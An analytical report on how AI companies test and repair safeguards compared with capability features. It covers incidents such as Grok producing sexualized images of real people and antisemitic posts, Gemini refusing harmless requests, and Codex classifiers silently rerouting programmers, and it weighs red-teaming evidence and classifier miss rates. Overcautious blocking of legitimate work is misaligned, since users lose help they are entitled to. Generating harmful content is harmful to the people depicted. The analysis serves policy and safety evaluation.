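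On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool and made them easier to identify, but it didn't change what Grok would do for subscribers. On January 14, according to DW, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This block applied everywhere and to all users, including subscribers. X blocked users from generating new images of real people in such clothing only in places where those images are illegal.

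The block didn't cover everything at first. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that people could still make the edits on X. xAI had also left Grok's separate app and website without the safeguard. Futurism reported that on January 15 they still produced photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain, where regulators were already looking into X.

Delays of a few days matter much more here than in the Gemini case. At 2,000 images an hour, each extra day would add 48,000 images, and many of the people in them couldn't get every copy removed. If xAI had switched off all editing of photos of people on January 9, as Google did with Gemini's images of people in 2024, it would have stopped the harm on X at once and could have restored harmless edits later. Instead, xAI kept the feature running while it built narrower restrictions.

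The testing that xAI promised after the July incident evidently didn't prevent this one. The earlier fault was in a chatbot's instructions, so the new tests may not have covered images.

### How long the repairs took

| Case | Stated evidence at release | What went wrong | How people noticed | Time to repair | Testing before return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Goals of the tuning, but no results | Wrong ethnicities; refusals of harmless requests | Pictures spread online | Paused after about three weeks; began to return six months later | New evaluation sets and red-teaming, without published results |
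| Codex cybersecurity classifiers, February 2026 | Precaution, without a false positive rate | Programmers got an older model without notice | A customer read the logs | Perhaps a few days; notices came later | Not described |
| ChatGPT's age prediction, from January 2026 | Signals used, but no error rate | Adults placed in the teen version | Adults complained | No end date; users appeal one by one | None, since the feature stayed on |
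| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | General claim of extensive evaluations | Antisemitic and violent posts | Posts were public | Disabled after 16 hours; back within days | Simulations of the posts that had triggered it |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Not stated | Sexualized images of real people | Images were public; researchers counted them | Partial limits on January 9 and 14; still incomplete on January 15 | None, since the feature stayed on |

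Repair times depended a lot on what the company had to change. xAI could delete a few lines of text and have Grok posting again in days. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was similarly quick because the company still had the previous version. Google had no earlier version of Gemini's image feature that did what the company wanted, so it had to build a new one.

Comparisons of repair speed also depend on what counts as a repair. Google stopped the bad images in the same week that they spread, then took six months to bring the feature back. It was faster to stop the harm than xAI was with its image editor, but by far the slowest of the three companies to give users a working product again. A slow return can be a sign of careful testing, so judging a company only on how soon a feature comes back gives it a reason to test less.

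Stopping the harm a safeguard causes can also remove protection. OpenAI could have ended the Codex complaints immediately by turning off the classifiers, but a model it treated as High in cybersecurity would then have lost one of its main safeguards. It could instead correct the software or let individual users verify themselves. Both are slower for the people affected, and verification leaves them to do the work of correcting the company's mistakes.

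### Which failures become public

A small collection like this can show that a kind of failure happens. Companies have tuned safeguards without allowing for obvious exceptions, adjusted classifiers while customers were using them, changed a prompt by accident, and protected one way of accessing a model but not another. Other developers could add a test for each of these failures, even if it has happened only once.

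We can't tell from these five cases how often safeguards or capability features fail. Nobody outside the companies knows how many updates they released without trouble, or how many they fixed before anyone complained. The Codex rerouting might have stayed unknown if one customer hadn't looked at the logs. Faults that staff find and fix quietly seldom reach the news, so the fact that outsiders noticed the trouble in all five cases doesn't mean companies rarely find their own faults.

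Whether a mistake becomes public also depends on what kind it is. People know when a filter blocks their harmless request, and they have an immediate reason to complain. When a filter misses a dangerous request, the user who made it usually keeps quiet, and a later victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. Suppose companies had 100 faults of each kind, and half of the overcautious ones became public but only one in twenty of the others. The public would hear about 50 overcautious faults and 5 that let harmful requests through, and might conclude that overcautious faults were ten times as common.

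The two Grok cases are exceptions that fit this explanation. Both involved too few safeguards, and both became public within days because Grok posts its answers publicly on X. Far fewer people would have known if Grok had given the same answers in private chats. Help with a biological weapon would almost always be given in private, so the lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that the filters against it work.

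Repair times are also biased, because companies tend to announce a repair when they finish it, and unfinished repairs have no date to report. An average over finished repairs would leave out ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI is still adjusting, and make repairs look faster than they are.

Laws on incident reporting will fill only part of the gap. California's law covers critical safety incidents, and a classifier sending programmers to an older model is unlikely to count as one. To calculate failure rates, researchers would need a list of every change a company released, including those it reversed before users noticed, and the dates when staff found and fixed each fault. Companies already keep much of this information for their own engineers but have little reason to publish it, because the company with the most complete list would appear to make the most mistakes.

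## Are safeguards held to a higher or a lower standard than capabilities?

Past failures can't show whether safeguards are held to a higher or a lower standard than capabilities, because nobody outside the companies knows how many changes went well. It is more direct to compare what one company published about its safeguards and its capabilities at a single launch.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 covers both the model's abilities and its new safeguards. It has 56 pages of benchmarks and about four pages on attacks against the new cybersecurity safeguards. These page counts are only a rough guide, because nearly 120 other pages assess the model's own conduct, which is also safety evidence, and because Anthropic has good reason to keep some details of its safeguards from attackers.

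### One system card, side by side

| | Capabilities | New cybersecurity safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Scores on fixed sets of tasks | Successful attacks, with hours or attempts |
| Compared with | Earlier Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mostly earlier Claude models |
| Repetition | Usually five trials | Different for each tester |
| Outside evidence | Some benchmarks run by other companies | Several red teams, some still working |
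| Left for later | Little | Fewer false positives; the rest of the red-teaming |

The capability results are easier to compare. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, Anthropic reported 80% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran its own benchmark and reported the scores itself.

Some of these figures are less precise than they look. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. With about 445 trials for each model, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Running GPT-5.5 with the same software, Anthropic got 83% and the benchmark's maintainer got 81%. Anthropic gives margins of error in its tables on harmful requests but not in its main table of benchmark scores.

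The closest thing to a miss rate for the safeguards comes from the test of breaking into software, where the classifiers missed 3 of 410 attempts, or 0.7%. But those attempts involved only 41 flaws, all in one component of the Chrome browser, and the test didn't include efforts to get around the classifiers. The evidence about determined attackers came from red-teaming, which lasted from a few hours to about 1,000 hours.

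The card has no matching section on attacks against the new biology classifiers. Anthropic judged that the classifiers significantly reduced the risk, and planned to discuss their effect further in a later Risk Report. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it didn't think such states were prioritizing this.

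Terminal-Bench gives some idea of how much Anthropic's decision to launch with broad filters reduced performance for users. A safeguard transferred the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5.

The evidence for the safeguards was thinner, even though more depended on it. If Anthropic had overestimated Fable 5's coding score by five points, customers would have gotten a slightly worse product, but underestimating the classifiers' miss rate by the same amount would have let through one more harmful request in every 20 than it expected. The evidence was thinner partly because attackers change their methods when a filter blocks them, while coding problems stay the same as a model works on them.

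### When is a safeguard worth releasing?

A safeguard is worth releasing if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its false positives, computing costs and delay. How strong the evidence must be depends on what the company would do without the safeguard.

Let *H* be the expected harm from the unprotected model and *s* the share of that harm the safeguard stops. *F*, *C* and *D* are the costs of false positives, computing and delay, and *B* is the benefit of having the model. If the company would otherwise release the model unprotected, it should add the safeguard when

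s × H > F + C + D

If it would otherwise not release the model at all, it should go ahead with the safeguard only when

B − F − C > (1 − s) × H

Delay drops out of the second formula because a late release still brings more benefit than none.

Clymer and colleagues estimate risk in the same three situations: with no model, with an unprotected model and with a protected one.

Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 million a month and would cause expected harm of $1 billion a month without safeguards. A filter costs $3 million a month in false positives, $1 million in computing and $1 million in delay, spread over the model's life. All of these numbers are invented. The last two columns show the net gain from releasing the protected model, in millions of dollars a month:

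| Share of harm stopped | Harm remaining | Compared with releasing the model unprotected | Compared with not releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 995 | 0 | −899 |
| 40% | 600 | +395 | −504 |
| 90% | 100 | +895 | −4 |
| 95% | 50 | +945 | +46 |
| 99% | 10 | +985 | +86 |

If the company is going to release the model anyway, the filter is worth adding once it stops more than 0.5% of the harm. To justify releasing a model that the company would otherwise hold back, the filter has to stop more than 90.4%. A filter that stops 40% is therefore well worth adding to a model that people already use, but it falls far short of making an unreleased model safe enough to release.

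Suppose testing has shown only that the filter stops between 40% and 99% of the harm. That is enough to justify adding it to a model already on sale, and more testing wouldn't change the decision. It isn't enough to justify releasing a model that the company would otherwise hold back, because the result could be anything from a loss of $504 million a month to a gain of $86 million. More testing would be very valuable in the second case.

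Some safeguards aren't worth adding even if they work perfectly. If the unprotected model caused only $4 million of harm a month, this filter would cost more than it could save.

The rule also helps explain why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude biology filter. Suppose biology makes up 5% of a model's value and a precise filter would take two more months to develop. If the developer held back the model for those two months, users would lose 20 times as much value as they would from blocking all biology. Fable 5's users lost even less from the block, because Opus 4.8 still answered most of their blocked questions. But this reasoning works only if the crude filter stops dangerous requests at least as well as the precise one would.

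The rule is hard to apply to a real launch because companies don't publish most of the numbers. For example, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. Readers can't tell from this how much of the harm the classifiers had to stop.

The rule also adds up gains and losses that go to different people. The company and its customers get most of the benefits, while the victims of an attack may never have used the product. Clymer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting the expected harm a release may add, however large its benefits. With a limit of $20 million a month, the filter in the example would have to stop more than 98% of the harm instead of 90.4%.

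### The case that the bar is too high

People may hold safeguards to too high a standard because they notice the drawbacks more than the benefits. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI tools that help people make decisions. When a decision turns out badly, a review often finds that the tool contributed, so the tool gets the blame. It gets less credit for good decisions. The paper concludes that a rational person may avoid a tool even though it improves results.

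When a filter blocks a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist knows it was a mistake, but when it blocks an attacker, nobody can tell whether the attack would have succeeded. A manager who hears only from annoyed customers could easily decide that the filter isn't worth the trouble.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic objected to the government's June order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to force a recall. Loukides, in the technology newsletter O'Reilly Radar, argues more generally that a classifier is certain to stop everything dangerous only if it rejects everything.

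Customers want fewer false positives, while officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which would mean no misses. A company can't satisfy both just by moving a classifier's threshold.

The argument about visible drawbacks has a serious weakness, because a filter's misses seldom become public either. People may therefore judge strict filters too harshly and weak ones too leniently. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a filter it knew would frustrate biologists, despite the visible drawbacks.

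### The case that the bar is too low

Nathan Lambert, whose objection helped get Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI research changed, thought Anthropic had approved the safeguard too easily. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argues that a company whose leaders treated safety procedures as non-negotiable wouldn't have released the model with such an unclear filter in one of its main areas of concern. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic quickly switched to one, which suggests that it could have used one from the start. Lambert wrote that the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

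He complained about a safeguard that treated users badly. Others worry about safeguards that make a dangerous model look safe. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, found that most companies reported test results from either before or after they added safeguards, but not both. Its researchers tested several leading models both ways and found that GPT-4o had dangerous abilities and often complied with harmful requests. GPT-4o is an old model, but outsiders still need both results, because a hidden ability comes back if the safeguard hiding it fails.

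Short tests make this worse because attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. The change to Anthropic's safety policy that Zvi Mowshowitz criticized also makes it worse, because weak evidence for a safeguard no longer automatically stops a release.

Clymer and colleagues warn that tests with overly cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. If a test keeps predicting disasters that don't happen, the people who decide on releases may start ignoring its results.

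Strict rules can also make companies less honest about what their models can do. GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Anthropic used this as an argument for changing the policy, but it is at least as good an argument for letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached a threshold. That would remove much of the temptation without lowering the standard.

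### The case for different standards

Anthropic defended Fable 5's broad biology filter by comparing the two kinds of error. A false positive frustrates a legitimate user, who can usually ask another model instead. Failing to block misuse could lead to a catastrophe that can't be reversed, such as an epidemic.

This is a good reason to accept many false positives, but how many depends on the expected cost of a miss relative to a false positive. Suppose a false positive costs a user $1, and each harmful request that the filter misses has a one in a billion chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of a miss is then $1,000, so the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. It could be working well even if 99% of the requests it blocked were harmless.

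If the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion instead, the expected cost of a miss is only $1. The filter should then block a request only when the request is more likely harmful than not. Calling the possible harm catastrophic therefore isn't enough to justify a very strict filter. The company also has to estimate how likely a missed request is to cause that harm, which is the hardest number to get.

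False positives in biology can also do irreversible harm. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The biology filter kept most of that help from the public. If this delays a treatment, people who die in the meantime won't be helped by later improvements to the filter.

If misses are worse than false positives, companies should publish better evidence about misses. Anthropic published better evidence about false positives than about misses when it narrowed the biology filter in August.

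Reversibility also matters for capabilities. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. An irreversible capability release may need stronger evidence than a filter that a company can switch off in an hour. The standard should therefore depend on what happens if the company is wrong, and the changes that need the strongest evidence include any safeguard that a company relies on to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

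### Proposals for common standards

Several proposals would have companies answer the same questions about safeguards and capabilities. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results with and without safeguards in a standard format, meet minimum transparency requirements, and let governments test the unprotected model. Anthropic already does some of this. It published coding scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only Mythos 5's scores on most cybersecurity tests. Reporting both sets of results requires more testing, and every outsider with access to an unprotected model is another possible source of leaks.

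Companies could also publish their filters' miss rates. Measuring these on a fixed test needn't take long. By the same rule of thumb as for rare harms, a filter that blocks 300 harmful requests without a miss probably misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. Choosing requests that resemble real attacks is harder. A company could train its filter on a public test, so an independent body would have to keep the test requests secret and replace them as attackers find new methods. Companies would still need red-teaming.

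Fixing pass marks in advance would make it harder for developers to call whatever result they get good enough. The AI Security Institute argues that developers' release decisions can become transparent if they can set thresholds for safeguards at each level of risk. The marks would have to vary, because in the earlier example the same filter needed to stop 0.5% of the harm in one situation and 90.4% in another. A single number for every filter, like those in China's standard, would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Regulators could standardize the method for calculating the mark instead.

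A mark can also turn out to be wrong, or give companies a reason to hide bad results. One compromise would be to let a company release a model that misses its mark, but only after publishing the result and explaining the decision. Outsiders could then see how often companies make exceptions.

Independent tests would help because developers' own tests can be badly misleading. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a medical example. Epic, a maker of hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

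The main drawback of independent testing is the delay. In the earlier example, waiting a month for outside testers would cost $86 million if the filter turned out to stop 99% of the harm. If it stopped only 85%, the same wait would avoid a net loss of $54 million. A short delay is therefore easier to justify when a company is very unsure how good its filter is. People skilled at attacking these systems are also scarce, and every company wants them just before a launch.

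Anthropic wants governments to go beyond the voluntary standard it proposed in June and pass laws that apply equally to every leading developer. This would reduce careful companies' disadvantage when competitors launch sooner with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic and its partners are drafting the scale for rating jailbreaks, and companies that help write a standard can make it easier for themselves to meet. Outside testers and the people who would be harmed should have a say in where the scale's thresholds are set.

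If capability features had to meet the same standard as safeguards, they would be harder to release too. Before releasing a personality update like OpenAI's, for example, a company would have to set a maximum rate of sycophantic answers and let outsiders measure it. For a small update, this could take longer than building the update. It would make more sense to require outside tests only for changes that could do serious harm before the company noticed and reversed them, and to let companies test the rest themselves.
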